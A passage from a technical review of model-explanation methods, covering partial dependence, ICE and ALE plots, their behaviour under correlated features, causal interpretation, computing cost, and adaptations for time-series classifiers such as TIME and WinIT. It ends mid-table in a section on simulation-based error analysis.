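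These crossing curves describe the model, which could have learned an interaction from noise. To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues generated 19 artificial data sets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, trained a model on each, and mixed the real ICE plot with the 19 others. A viewer guessing at random would have a one-in-twenty chance of picking the real plot. They report that the real plot was clearly identifiable. The test is fair only if the viewer has not seen the real plot before.

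ICE curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare, so centred ICE plots subtract from each curve its value at one chosen point, usually the smallest value of the feature. In the example above, both curves then start at 0, and one falls to −0.8 while the other rises to 0.8. Centring removes the level of each prediction, so a centred plot doesn't show which class the model would choose.

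Several methods look for which cases have which kind of curve. VINE groups ICE curves of similar shape, then looks for a simple rule, based on the other features, that describes each group. REPID (Regional Effect Plots with implicit Interaction Detection) looks for the rules directly by splitting the cases as a decision tree would, choosing the split that makes the curves within each part most alike. It then draws one PD curve per part. GADGET extends this approach to several features at once and to other kinds of effect curve.

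In the example, REPID would first subtract each curve's mean, which leaves the values +0.4 and −0.4 for cases with x₂ = 0 and the reverse for cases with x₂ = 1. The average of the two curves is 0 at both points, so each curve's squared distance from the average is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Splitting the cases by x₂ reduces this distance to 0, and the two regional PD curves then show the full effect of 0.8.

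A search that makes one split at a time can miss more complicated patterns. If the effect of x₁ depends on whether x₂ and x₃ agree, splitting on x₂ alone would leave both parts as mixed as before, and the search might stop there.

### Correlated features

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every recorded reach, that their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the classifier computes

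p = 0.4 + 0.1·x₁ + 0.5·(x₁ − x₂)²

The squared term is zero for every recorded reach, so the model's real predictions rise in a straight line from 0.4 to 0.5. The PD calculation sets x₁ to v and leaves x₂ alone, which brings the squared term to life:

PD(v) = 0.4 + 0.1·v + 0.5·E[(v − X₂)²]

For X₂ uniform between 0 and 1, the mean of X₂ is 1/2 and the mean of its square is 1/3. The expectation is therefore v² − v + 1/3, and

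PD(v) = 0.567 − 0.4·v + 0.5·v²

At v = 0, 0.5 and 1 this gives 0.567, 0.492 and 0.667, so the curve falls and then climbs to a probability that the model never gives to a recorded reach. The arithmetic is correct, and the classifier would produce these averages if such hand shapes turned up. But the bend comes entirely from combinations that never occurred in training, where no data constrained the model's predictions.

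Flexible classifiers develop behaviour like this without any squared term in their design. In *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained random forests on data where only x₁ influenced the outcome and x₂ was strongly correlated with it. Where there were data, the forests' predictions followed x₁. Where one feature was large and the other small, there were no data, and the predictions varied with x₂ as well. A tree's prediction in those regions is the average for a group of training cases with either a similar x₁ or a similar x₂, depending on the order of the tree's splits.

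Linear models don't have this problem. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the slope of the PD curve equals the feature's coefficient, however correlated the features are. The distortion requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination they describe as very common. The grasping study had both, since it used a forest on finger distances that vary together.

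### Conditional averages and ALE

One way to avoid impossible cases is to average only over cases whose feature value really is close to v:

M(v) = E[ f(v, C) | X₁ = v ]

Friedman had argued against this average, and its graph is now called an M-plot. Unlike the PD curve, an M-plot uses only combinations of feature values that fit the data, but it mixes a feature's effect with the effects of everything that varies with it.

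Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both faults. A journal version by Apley and Zhu (2020) has the same title. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the prediction with the feature set to the upper end of the interval, and subtract the prediction with the feature set to the lower end. Leave all other features alone.
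3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

In the model with the squared term, using intervals 0.1 wide, a reach with both features at 0.43 falls in the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 and gives a difference of 0.01 + 0.5·(0.07² − 0.03²) = 0.012. A reach with both at 0.47 gives 0.008. The squared term's contributions cancel on average over the interval, leaving an average difference of 0.01, so ten intervals add up to a rise of 0.1. The slope of p with respect to x₁ gives the same result, because it is 0.1 + (x₁ − x₂), which equals 0.1 wherever the two features are equal.

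ALE still uses altered cases, but it moves each one by no more than the width of an interval. Subtracting two predictions for the same case also removes x₂'s own contribution, which the M-plot leaves in. After the shift in step 4, the height of an ALE curve no longer represents a probability, and only its rises and falls are meaningful.

When features are correlated, different models can give identical predictions on the recorded data, and ALE does not solve this problem. The four models below give the same predictions for every recorded reach, 0.4 at one end and 0.5 at the other.

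| Model | PD of x₁ at 0, 0.5 and 1 | Rise in ALE | Rise in M-plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.1·x₁ | 0.400, 0.450, 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 + 0.1·x₂ | 0.450, 0.450, 0.450 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 + 0.05·(x₁ + x₂) | 0.425, 0.450, 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 + 0.1·x₁ + 0.5·(x₁ − x₂)² | 0.567, 0.492, 0.667 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

No test on such data can show which of the four classifiers is best. The PD curves differ because the formulas differ, so they describe the models correctly. They do not show which finger carries the information, because in these data both fingers carry all of it. Which formula training produces may depend on something as trivial as a random seed. Accuracy on real cases also does not constrain how a model behaves on other inputs, so a developer can deliberately build a model whose PD curve misleads.

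### The dispute over PD and ALE

Apley and Zhu argue that PD curves can be badly wrong when features are strongly correlated, because the curves require the model to extrapolate. In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) accepts this for flexible models but argues that ALE has its own flaw when correlated features also interact.

Her example is a formula with a known interaction:

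y = 200 + x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂

where x₁ has a mean of 10 and x₂ a mean of 50. The effect of one more unit of x₂ is −0.5 + 0.1·x₁. Averaged over all cases, this is 0.5, and the PD curve is a straight line with that slope at any correlation. The ALE curve averages the same effect only over cases near each value of x₂. With a correlation of 0.9, cases with a high x₂ also tend to have a high x₁, so the ALE slope grows from 0.14 at x₂ = 40 to 0.86 at x₂ = 60. With a correlation of −0.9, it shrinks from 0.86 to 0.14. One formula thus produces curves that bend in opposite directions, depending on the data.

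Grömping considers this a defect, because part of the interaction ends up in a plot that should show the effect of x₂ alone. Apley had anticipated the objection with an even simpler model, x₁·x₂, where both features average zero. The PD curve for x₁ is flat, but the ALE curve is U-shaped when the features are positively correlated. When x₁ is negative, x₂ is usually negative too, so raising x₁ tends to lower the output. When x₁ is positive, x₂ is usually positive, so raising x₁ tends to increase the output. He thought the U shape was arguably more informative, but called the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret single-feature curves in isolation when interactions are strong. Grömping replies that one could use the same reasoning to defend the M-plot, which everyone rejects.

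PD averages a feature's effect over all cases, including those that could never have the value in question, while ALE gives the effect among only the cases that do have it. Grömping's case for PD is strongest when the model is right everywhere, as a correctly specified formula is. A forest trained on correlated finger distances is not right everywhere, so Apley and Zhu's criticism of PD is stronger there. Agreement between the two curves is some reassurance, and they were nearly identical on Apley's larger data set, census records of 30,162 people.

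Grömping does not recommend using PD curves alone either. She suggests adding ICE curves with the real predictions marked on them, as Goldstein and colleagues do. For strongly correlated features, she proposes a stratified PD plot, which divides the cases into, say, four groups by the value of the correlated feature, computes a PD curve for each group, and draws it only over the range of values that occurs in that group. This removes the worst of the impossible combinations and also shows interactions. It doesn't help when the features are equal in every case, because each group then covers only a short stretch of the axis and the curves never overlap.

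### Features that carry no information about the class

Suppose one sensor records z + t, where z is +1 when the hand is reaching for a cup and −1 when it is reaching for a pen, and t is the tilt of the hand. A second sensor records only t. People tilt their hands the same way for both objects, so the second reading can't be used by itself to tell which object the hand is reaching for. The best classifier still uses it, because subtracting it from the first reading gives z.

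Statisticians call the second reading a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of explanation methods do with one. In their model, x₁ contains the class plus noise and x₂ contains only noise, and the two noises have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. Up to a scale factor, the best score is

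x₁ − c·(s₁/s₂)·x₂

The PD curve for x₂ is therefore a sloping line unless c is zero. The ALE curve would also slope, because the score has the same slope in x₂ for every case. The M-plot is flat, because as x₂ changes, the average of x₁ among cases with that x₂ shifts just enough to cancel x₂'s effect on the score. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's, so looking only at the steepest curves does not prevent a reader from mistaking a suppressor for an informative feature.

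Wilming and colleagues count the slope as a failure because they follow *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) in defining a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Under this definition, a method that highlights x₂ is wrong. But an engineer who used the definition to decide which sensors to keep would drop the tilt sensor, and the classifier would then make more mistakes. She would be equally mistaken to infer from the PD curve that tilt indicates which object the person wants.

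The phrase "the classifier relies on x₂" is clearest when it means only that the model's output changes when x₂ changes and the other features stay the same. Whether x₂ is associated with the class is a question about the data, which an M-plot or a simple scatter plot of the recordings can help answer. Both questions are separate from how much accuracy would drop without x₂.

Even in this narrow sense, a PD curve is better evidence that the output depends on a feature than that it doesn't. A curve that is not flat proves that the output depends on the feature for some combination of inputs, though perhaps only for impossible ones. If the 0.1·x₁ term were removed from the model with the squared term, its predictions for recorded reaches would be constant, but its PD curve would still bend. A flat curve proves very little, as the model with two agreeing features showed.

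### When a PD curve is causal

Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's formula is identical to one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Pearl's back-door adjustment gives the probability of an outcome Y if someone intervened to set X to v:

P(Y | do(X = v)) = average over C of P(Y | X = v, C)

If the classifier's probabilities are close to the true P(Y | X, C), the right-hand side is approximately its PD curve. The equation holds only if the other features C meet the back-door criterion, which has two conditions. No feature in C may be an effect of X, and together the features must block every "back-door path", a chain of causal links between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Such paths typically run through a common cause of X and Y.

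Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading needs an accurate model, knowledge of the causal structure and a suitable plot. They try this on house prices in 506 areas around Boston, with air pollution as the feature. They consider it reasonable to assume that pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms. The PD curves are roughly level until pollution reaches a certain point and then drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal, because an unmeasured factor that affects both pollution and prices could also produce it. In another example, on the fuel consumption of cars, different algorithms gave different directions for the effect of acceleration.

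The glove system doesn't meet the criterion. The choice of object shapes the hand, so an arrow runs directly from the class to the feature, and no other feature can block that path. In a similar example from Zhao and Hastie, a teacher can estimate from a student's grade how long the student studied, but adding points to the grade doesn't change the hours studied.

Early classification can also violate the other condition, even when the feature influences the outcome. If the chosen feature summarises the first 20 time steps and C contains measurements from later steps, some of the later values may be effects of the earlier ones. Holding them fixed removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

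### Computing cost

For the grasping data, computing PD curves with 50 grid values takes 164,400 predictions. ALE takes 6,576, because it needs only two predictions per case and feature, regardless of the number of intervals. On the census data, Apley needed about 9 seconds to compute an ALE curve and about 9 minutes to compute a PD curve with 100 grid values.

Decision trees allow a much faster way to compute exact PD curves. Suppose a tree outputs 0.8 for cases with x₁ above 0.3 and x₂ below 0.6. If 40% of the cases have x₂ below 0.6, this branch adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the PD curve of x₁ at every value above 0.3, and nothing at lower values. An algorithm can find such shares in one pass through the data and reuse them for all grid values.

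In *WOODELF++*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) use this structure by handling each path through a tree separately. They tested their program on 472,432 card transactions with 397 features and a model of 100 trees. The times below are for computing exact PD curves for all features on an ordinary processor, and the two longest are estimates. FastPD is an earlier fast algorithm for trees.

| Task | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
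|---|---|---|---|
| 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 100 grid values | 19 hours | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| All pairs of features, 5 values each | 35 days | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

The last row matters most for the problems in this section, because a PD plot for a pair of features can reveal an interaction that leaves both single curves flat, and checking every pair is now fast enough to be practical. The speed also means that an analyst doesn't have to guess a suitable grid. A tree model's output changes only where a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds, so the curve only needs to be computed at those thresholds. For the transaction amount, 66 such points reproduced the curve exactly, while 100 evenly spaced ones missed some of its jumps.

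Friedman's approximate shortcut for trees was already fast. With 5 grid values, scikit-learn took 3.3 seconds to run it, less time than Woodelf++ took. However, Wettenstein and colleagues mention that the method is known to be inconsistent, because it can give different curves for two trees that make the same prediction for every input.

These programs do not directly speed up the plots in XMTC. A fast tree algorithm would draw one curve for each summary that DrCIF's trees split on, but XMTC's panels vary a whole channel, which changes many summaries at once.

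## What it means to vary a feature that is a time series

A PD plot has a single number on its horizontal axis, but one channel of one reach in the grasping study holds hundreds. Before computing the curve, an analyst has to choose a rule that turns each value on the axis into a whole altered series. Different rules can produce different curves from the same classifier and data.

### Ways to alter a channel

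For example, a finger moving steadily away from the thumb might give a channel the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three time steps. The channel's mean is 0.4 and its slope is 0.2 per step. The table shows five ways to raise the mean to 0.5.

| Operation | Result | Slope per step | Spread (highest minus lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded series) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hold at 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
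| Add 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Multiply by 1.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Change the last step to 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Use another reach's channel | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Setting every time step of the channel to v is the most literal version of the PD procedure. It tests how the classifier responds to a finger that stays at one distance from the thumb for the whole reach, but it removes both slope and spread. Adding 0.1 keeps both, so it tests the effect of the level alone. The range of shifts is limited, however, because the channels in the grasping study run from 0 to 1. Adding 0.5 to this one would take its last value to 1.1.

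Multiplying every value in a channel by the same factor changes both its level and its movement. To change only the movement, an analyst can multiply each value's distance from the channel's mean instead. With a factor of 1.5, the example series 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 becomes 0.1, 0.4, 0.7. The mean stays at 0.4, and the slope rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

Altering one time step or interval tests whether that moment matters, but it can create a sudden jump, such as the one from 0.4 to 0.9 in the table. Borrowing the channel from another reach avoids jumps within the channel and tests whether the classifier uses the channel at all. But it doesn't give a curve, because a borrowed series has no single value for the horizontal axis.

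The remaining option is to vary a summary such as the mean. All five altered series in the table have a mean of 0.5, so "set the mean to 0.5" is not yet a complete instruction. The simplest way to complete it is to shift each case by whatever amount it needs:

new series = recorded series − its own mean + m

With this rule, each ICE curve passes through the prediction for the unaltered case where m equals the recorded mean. The analyst can mark that point, as Goldstein and colleagues recommend. If the analyst instead replaces the channel with a constant, every prediction on the curve is for an altered case, unless the finger really did stay still.

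Some classifiers receive the summaries themselves as inputs, so an analyst could overwrite the mean and leave the other summaries unchanged. If the mean in the example became 0.7 while the maximum stayed at 0.6, the classifier would receive a combination of values that no series can have.

### Flat curves from a classifier that uses movement

Suppose a classifier computes the probability of "cup" as 0.3 plus the slope of the channel, and three recorded reaches have slopes of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Their real predictions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.4.

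If the analyst holds the channel constant at v, the slope is zero for every reach and the PD curve is flat at 0.3. If she shifts the channel, each reach keeps its slope and its prediction, and the PD curve is flat at 0.4. The PD curve shows the dependence only if she scales the amount of movement. The average prediction is then 0.3 with a factor of 0, 0.4 with a factor of 1, and 0.5 with a factor of 2.

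If the classifier ignored the channel, overwriting it with a constant would change nothing, and the constant-channel curve would be flat at the average of the real predictions, 0.4. A flat curve at any other height therefore proves that the output depends on the channel. A horizontal line at the average real prediction would make the difference in height visible on any PD plot.

The forest in the grasping study is susceptible to this problem because DrCIF also uses slopes, step-to-step changes and oscillations. These are all zero in a constant channel, so the curve shows only how the forest responds to the level when the finger never moves. The reaches it was trained on are not like that. Shifting the channel up or down also tests the level, but keeps the recorded movement.

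Sabbagh Gol and colleagues do not say which rule produced their PD plots. The horizontal axis covers the channel's range of values, which fits a constant channel or an adjusted mean better than a shift by a fixed amount. The choice of rule matters because they conclude from similar-looking curves that the y components (how far forward a fingertip is relative to the thumb) are ineffective for separating two classes. If they held the channels constant, the curves would look alike even if the fingers moved forward at different speeds for the two objects and the forest used that difference.

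### Dividing a series into segments

An analyst who suspects that one part of the movement matters can divide the series into segments and alter one at a time. In *timeXplain*, Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) compared several ways to fill an altered segment. The simplest is to use zeros, but this can create large jumps at the segment's edges. Other options are the average of many series, random noise with a similar mean and spread, or the same segment from another series. They cite experiments in which segments from other series gave explanations at least as faithful to the classifier as those from constant values. When the series differ greatly from one another, they prefer averages or noise because the result then depends less on which series supplies the replacement.

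The framework can also remove a band of frequencies from a series or reset its mean or standard deviation. It uses SHAP, which divides a single prediction into contributions from different parts of the input, so it produces one score per segment or frequency band rather than a curve.

Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that when a classifier works with frequencies, deleting a spike from its input also weakens certain frequencies. The prediction changes, and the method marks the spike as important although the classifier may not use spikes at all. DrCIF uses both local values and frequencies, so a high score for a segment would not show whether the forest had used the level there or an oscillation across the whole series.

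Using a few wide segments can give several separate events a single score, while using many narrow ones requires many more predictions and gives noisier results. Mujkanovic and colleagues used at most 30 segments in their experiments. Thirty segments would divide a 380-step reach into pieces of 12 or 13 steps, or about 13 milliseconds each.

In *Development of Interpretable Machine Learning Models to Detect Arrhythmia*, Verma (2022) drew PD plots for a neural network that assigned heartbeats recorded from 47 people to eight types. Verma cut every beat into 11 segments, replaced the data points in each segment with their average, and drew a PD curve for each segment. The curves for segments 1 and 5 were similar and the others all differed, but Verma could not work out from them how the network made its predictions and called the plots "extremely uninformative".

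Verma gives three reasons. Partial dependence assumes that features are uncorrelated, but neighbouring parts of a heartbeat are correlated. The average curve can hide differences between individual beats. The plots also gave no number for comparing segments.

The last two problems have remedies. ICE curves show differences between beats, and Szepannek's framework measures how much of a model's predictions a PD plot accounts for. The correlation is harder to address. Averaging probably lost information too, since a sharp spike of 0, 0.9, 0 and a flat stretch of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 have the same mean.

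The segments were still useful in another test, in which Verma scrambled each segment's values across beats and measured the loss of accuracy. For most of the classifiers, including the neural network with the PD plots, scrambling segments 5 to 7 reduced accuracy the most. These segments contain the QRS complex, the tall spike in each heartbeat. The scores identified the most important segments, which the eleven curves of different shapes had not. They did not show whether a higher or lower voltage made a given diagnosis more likely, which is what a PD curve is meant to show.

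### Partial dependence at each prediction time

Time can also enter through the output. A time-to-event model predicts how long it will be until something happens, such as a patient leaving hospital. Many of these models give a probability for every future day, so a feature can have a different effect on each one. Baniecki, Sobieski and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare*, extended ICE and PD curves to this case. With fₜ for the prediction about time t:

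ICEₜ(v) = fₜ(v, c)

PDₜ(v) = (1/n) · [ fₜ(v, c₁) + fₜ(v, c₂) + … + fₜ(v, cₙ) ]

The analyst repeats the same procedure for each time t and gets a surface over feature value and time. For a feature with two values, such as present or absent, the surface reduces to two lines plotted against time.

Baniecki and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays of 1,235 patients in Warsaw. Their model used age, sex and 17 findings that radiologists had noted in the reports. When the X-ray showed medical devices such as tubes or electrode leads, the average predicted probability of still being in hospital 20 days later was 0.25 higher. They consider this a potentially harmful bias, because devices usually indicate that a patient is severely ill. The difference describes the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that removing the devices would shorten a patient's stay. The model was only moderately accurate.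 In cross-validation, this type of model with these features put about 65% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

The surface can be hard to read when a feature has many values, and Baniecki and colleagues mention information overload as a risk. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) describes a simpler version that averages over time to produce an ordinary PD curve. Averaging can hide an effect that reverses. If a treatment raises the probability of survival by 0.1 in the early years and lowers it by 0.1 for an equal period afterwards, the averaged curve is flat.

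The same formula works for an early classifier if fₜ stands for the model with window length t. Here t is the amount of data the model has received, whereas in the hospital example t is the future day that the prediction is about and the X-ray findings are fixed. Holding a channel at 0.5 therefore overwrites more values as t grows, from 10 in the shortest window of the grasping study to 380 in the recommended one. Two curves at different window lengths differ partly because the analyst has replaced more of the movement in the longer window.

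### When a channel matters

PD curves for whole channels do not show which part of the recording the classifier uses. TIME and WinIT, two methods from 2021, address this by removing information from part of a series and measuring the effect.

Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, proposed TIME (Temporal Importance Model Explanation), which describes a model's use of each channel across a whole data set:

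1. Replace the channel in each case with the same channel from other cases, and measure how much the model's error increases.
2. If the increase is statistically significant, search for the shortest stretch of time that accounts for nearly all of it.
3. Shuffle the time steps within that stretch. If the error increases again, the model depends on their order.

Step 3 shuffles a channel's values in time, which removes their order but keeps their mean and spread. For example, shuffling 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 into 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 destroys the steady rise. Replacing the channel with a constant would remove the spread as well as the order.

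Sood and Craven tested TIME on 100 artificial data sets with ten channels of 20 time steps, where they knew the correct answer depended on five channels. TIME found 93.0% of the relevant channels, and 3.7% of those it reported were irrelevant. Ordinary permutation, which scrambles each time step separately, found 83.6%, and 16.4% of those it reported were irrelevant. The comparison is not quite even, because the other methods were set to report exactly as many features as were relevant, while TIME could report any number. When Sood and Craven capped TIME at the same number, it still found 92.2%, with 1.8% wrong. But TIME assumes that a model uses a single unbroken stretch of each channel, and the artificial models all did. A classifier that used only the start and end of a reach would not.

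They also applied TIME to a neural network that predicts deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. TIME identified 31 of the 76 channels as important, and the stretches that mattered were almost always recent hours. A network retrained on only those channels and stretches had an AUC of 0.836, against 0.838 for the original. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) Twenty networks retrained on random selections of 31 channels averaged 0.801. This supports the selection as a whole but does not confirm that each channel is important, since several may carry the same information.

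TIME requires series of equal length that start at a common point. The grasping data meet this condition up to step 380, while every reach is still under way. But swapping one finger's channel between reaches would create hand shapes that never occurred. Sood and Craven list such broken correlations between channels as a problem they had not solved.

WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) scores individual observations within one case. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed it for models that make a new prediction at every time step. Removing a single observation often has little effect because the next one is nearly the same. WinIT therefore removes longer stretches and takes a difference:

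importance of step a for the prediction at step b = (change when steps a to b are missing) − (change when steps a + 1 to b are missing)

If removing steps 5 to 8 changes the prediction at step 8 by 0.30, and removing steps 6 to 8 changes it by 0.10, WinIT gives step 5 a score of 0.20. A second model replaces the removed values with plausible ones based on the earlier steps. WinIT averages each step's scores over a window of later predictions, ten steps in the main experiments, so the final score can include delayed effects.

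To test this, Leung and colleagues generated data in which the correct class changed two steps after a spike in one channel. They measured how well each method ranked the decisive spike above all other observations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. WinIT scored 0.996. FIT (Feature Importance in Time), an earlier method that considers only the prediction at the same time step, scored 0.002, though it scored 0.803 without the delay. On a harder artificial data set, WinIT scored only 0.26, slightly below the 0.278 of Dynamask, a method that learns which observations it can blur without changing the prediction.

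On intensive care records, where nobody knows the correct ranking of observations, hiding the 5% that each method ranked highest lowered the AUC by 0.098 for WinIT and 0.068 for Dynamask. WinIT remained ahead under two other rules for hiding observations, but the order of some of the other methods changed.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

WinIT's lead did not carry over to newer benchmarks. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), which used the same kind of ranking measure, WinIT scored 0.507 on the FreqShapes benchmark and 0.305 on heart recordings. Integrated gradients, an older general-purpose method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each input as the inputs move from neutral values to their real ones, scored 0.752 and 0.418. In Leung and colleagues' test with an immediate spike, integrated gradients had scored 0.378 and WinIT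 a perfect 1.0. The best method evidently depends on the data and the model, so a good result on one benchmark is a weak reason to trust a method on finger movements.

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) found another weakness in FIT, the method WinIT builds on. FIT's scores jumped abruptly between neighbouring five-minute steps, although patients' measurements usually change smoothly. Smooth scores would be easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate.

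Researchers also disagree about what a correct score would be. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examines forecasting models with two inputs, where x₂ = d·x₁ for a fixed d. One model computes b·x₂ and another computes b·x₂ + g·(x₂ − d·x₁). The two models agree throughout the data because x₂ − d·x₁ is always zero there. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP nevertheless give x₁ a score of 0.20 in the second model, which the paper counts as a failure.

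The score is justified if "relies on" means that the output changes when x₁ alone changes, as it could if a sensor drifted, but the paper is right if the explanation should cover only inputs like those in the data. The paper's criticism of ShapTime, another variant of SHAP, applies either way, because ShapTime gave x₁ a score of 1.27 in the first model, whose formula doesn't contain x₁. According to the paper, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask come closest to its standard because they replace observations with plausible values, though they tend to score inputs that do matter too low.

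Tests that hide the top-ranked observations, like the one on intensive care records, also have problems. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked this kind of test against known answers, using eight artificial data sets in which the height or length of a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, distinguished two classes. They judged three general-purpose attribution methods by how well their scores matched the pattern's true location, and by how much the prediction suffered when they altered high-scoring time steps before low-scoring ones. The two measures correlated weakly, between −0.18 and 0.29 depending on the data set and class. The methods did better on the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of the eight data sets when judged by location, but better on the other class in six when judged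 by damage to the prediction.

Baer and colleagues did not test WinIT or TIME, but their result weakens the hospital evidence for WinIT, which is based on damage to predictions. Scoring a method against the known location is also imperfect. A classifier may recognise a sustained rise in level from its two edges alone, and a method that marked only those edges would score badly even though it described the classifier correctly.

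Most current methods for explaining time series models mask parts of the input, according to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), and some newer ones mask frequencies as well as time steps. The frequency-masking methods suit a classifier that uses oscillations better than a constant-channel PD curve does. They still produce scores for single predictions, so to find out whether a faster-opening hand makes "cup" more likely, an analyst has to vary the speed and plot the result.

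## Simulations in which the true effect is known

An analyst can check a classifier's predictions against the recorded classes, but has no such record to check a PD curve against. Most points on the curve come from altered cases, and nobody knows which object a hand would have grasped in a reach that never took place. Measuring a curve's error therefore requires a simulation, in which the researcher chooses the true function, generates artificial cases from it, trains a model on them and compares the model's curve with the true function's curve.

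### Two targets for the same curve

Before scoring a curve, the researcher has to decide what it should match. An engineer who wants to know how a particular glove classifier behaves takes the trained model as given, including its mistakes. Her target is the model's own PD curve, averaged over every reach that people might make. A curve computed from 274 reaches differs from that target only because the sample is finite. A scientist who wants to learn how finger positions relate to objects has a harder target, the curve of the process that generated the data, and the model's mistakes count as errors in his estimate of it. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) criticizes PD plots for this second use, which it distinguishes from a "model audit".

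Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define the second target by replacing the trained model in the PD formula with the true function. For a classifier, the true function gives the actual probability of each class at every combination of feature values. They point out that this target may not exist when features are strongly correlated. For example, nobody is 2 metres tall and weighs 4 kilograms, so there is no true outcome for such a person. A simulated formula still produces a value for that combination, so the score includes errors in regions where real data would have no right answer. Neither target is a causal effect unless the back-door conditions also hold.

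### Four sources of error

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measure PD and ALE curves against the second target and split the error at each feature value v into four parts:

mean squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

Model bias and model variance are defined over many repetitions of a study, each with new data and a newly trained model. Model bias is the difference between the average of the models' exact PD curves and the true curve. At a feature value v, it equals the models' systematic error with the feature set to v, averaged over all values of the other features. Some of those values rarely occur together with v, so systematic errors from extrapolation contribute to model bias. Model variance is how much the exact PD curves differ from one model to the next.

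The two estimation terms arise because an analyst has only n cases with which to approximate a model's exact curve. Estimation bias is the systematic part of the gap, and for PD it is zero if the model has not seen those cases in training. Estimation variance is the random part. A PD curve is an average of n ICE curves, so the usual rule for averages applies:

estimation variance at v = (1/n) · (variance of the ICE curves at v)

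The earlier model gives 0.9 when two features agree and 0.1 when they differ. At any value of x₁, half the ICE curves are at 0.9 and half at 0.1, so their variance is 0.16. With 100 cases, the PD curve has a standard deviation of √(0.16/100) = 0.04 around its true height of 0.5. Halving that standard deviation takes 400 cases.

If only the shape of the curve matters, the analyst can centre it by subtracting its mean. When the feature has no interactions in the model, all the ICE curves are parallel and become identical after centring, so the estimation variance is zero however few cases there are. In the first glove example, a single reach would give the slope of 0.5.

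ALE needs more data because it estimates the effect in each interval from only the cases inside it. With K equally filled intervals, its estimation variance is proportional to K/n instead of 1/n, although this variance also disappears when there are no interactions. ALE also has a bias from the width of the intervals, and another if some of them are empty.

Heiß and colleagues tested this on three formulas, adding random noise to the outcomes. Each data set also contained two features with no influence on the outcome.

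| Setting | True function | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁·x₂ | 4, normally distributed; x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 |
| Friedman's test function | 10·sin(π·x₁·x₂) + 20·(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10·x₄ + 5·x₅ | 7, independent |
| Wave interference | √(x₁² + x₂² + 2·x₁·x₂·cos(θ₁ − θ₂)) | 6, independent |

The study used two kinds of model. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up smooth curves for single features and, here, smooth surfaces for pairs of features. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. The study trained each kind both with carefully tuned settings and with settings chosen to make it overfit, that is, do well on its training data and poorly on new data. It did this with 1,250 and with 10,000 cases and repeated every combination 30 times.

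They also computed curves directly from the formulas, without a model, on samples of 10 to a million cases. On Friedman's function, the error of the PD curve for x₁, which interacts with x₂, fell roughly as 1/n. The error for x₄, which has no interactions, was negligible at every sample size. Both results agree with the theory. The trained models matched it less closely. Overfitted XGBoost had as much estimation variance for x₄ as for x₁, probably because it had learned interactions that the formula does not contain.

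### PD and ALE at a correlation of 0.9

The results in the correlated setting quantify the dispute between Apley and Grömping. The table gives the mean squared error of the curves for x₁ with 1,250 cases and tuned models. Each column uses curves averaged over a different set of cases.

| Curve and model | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
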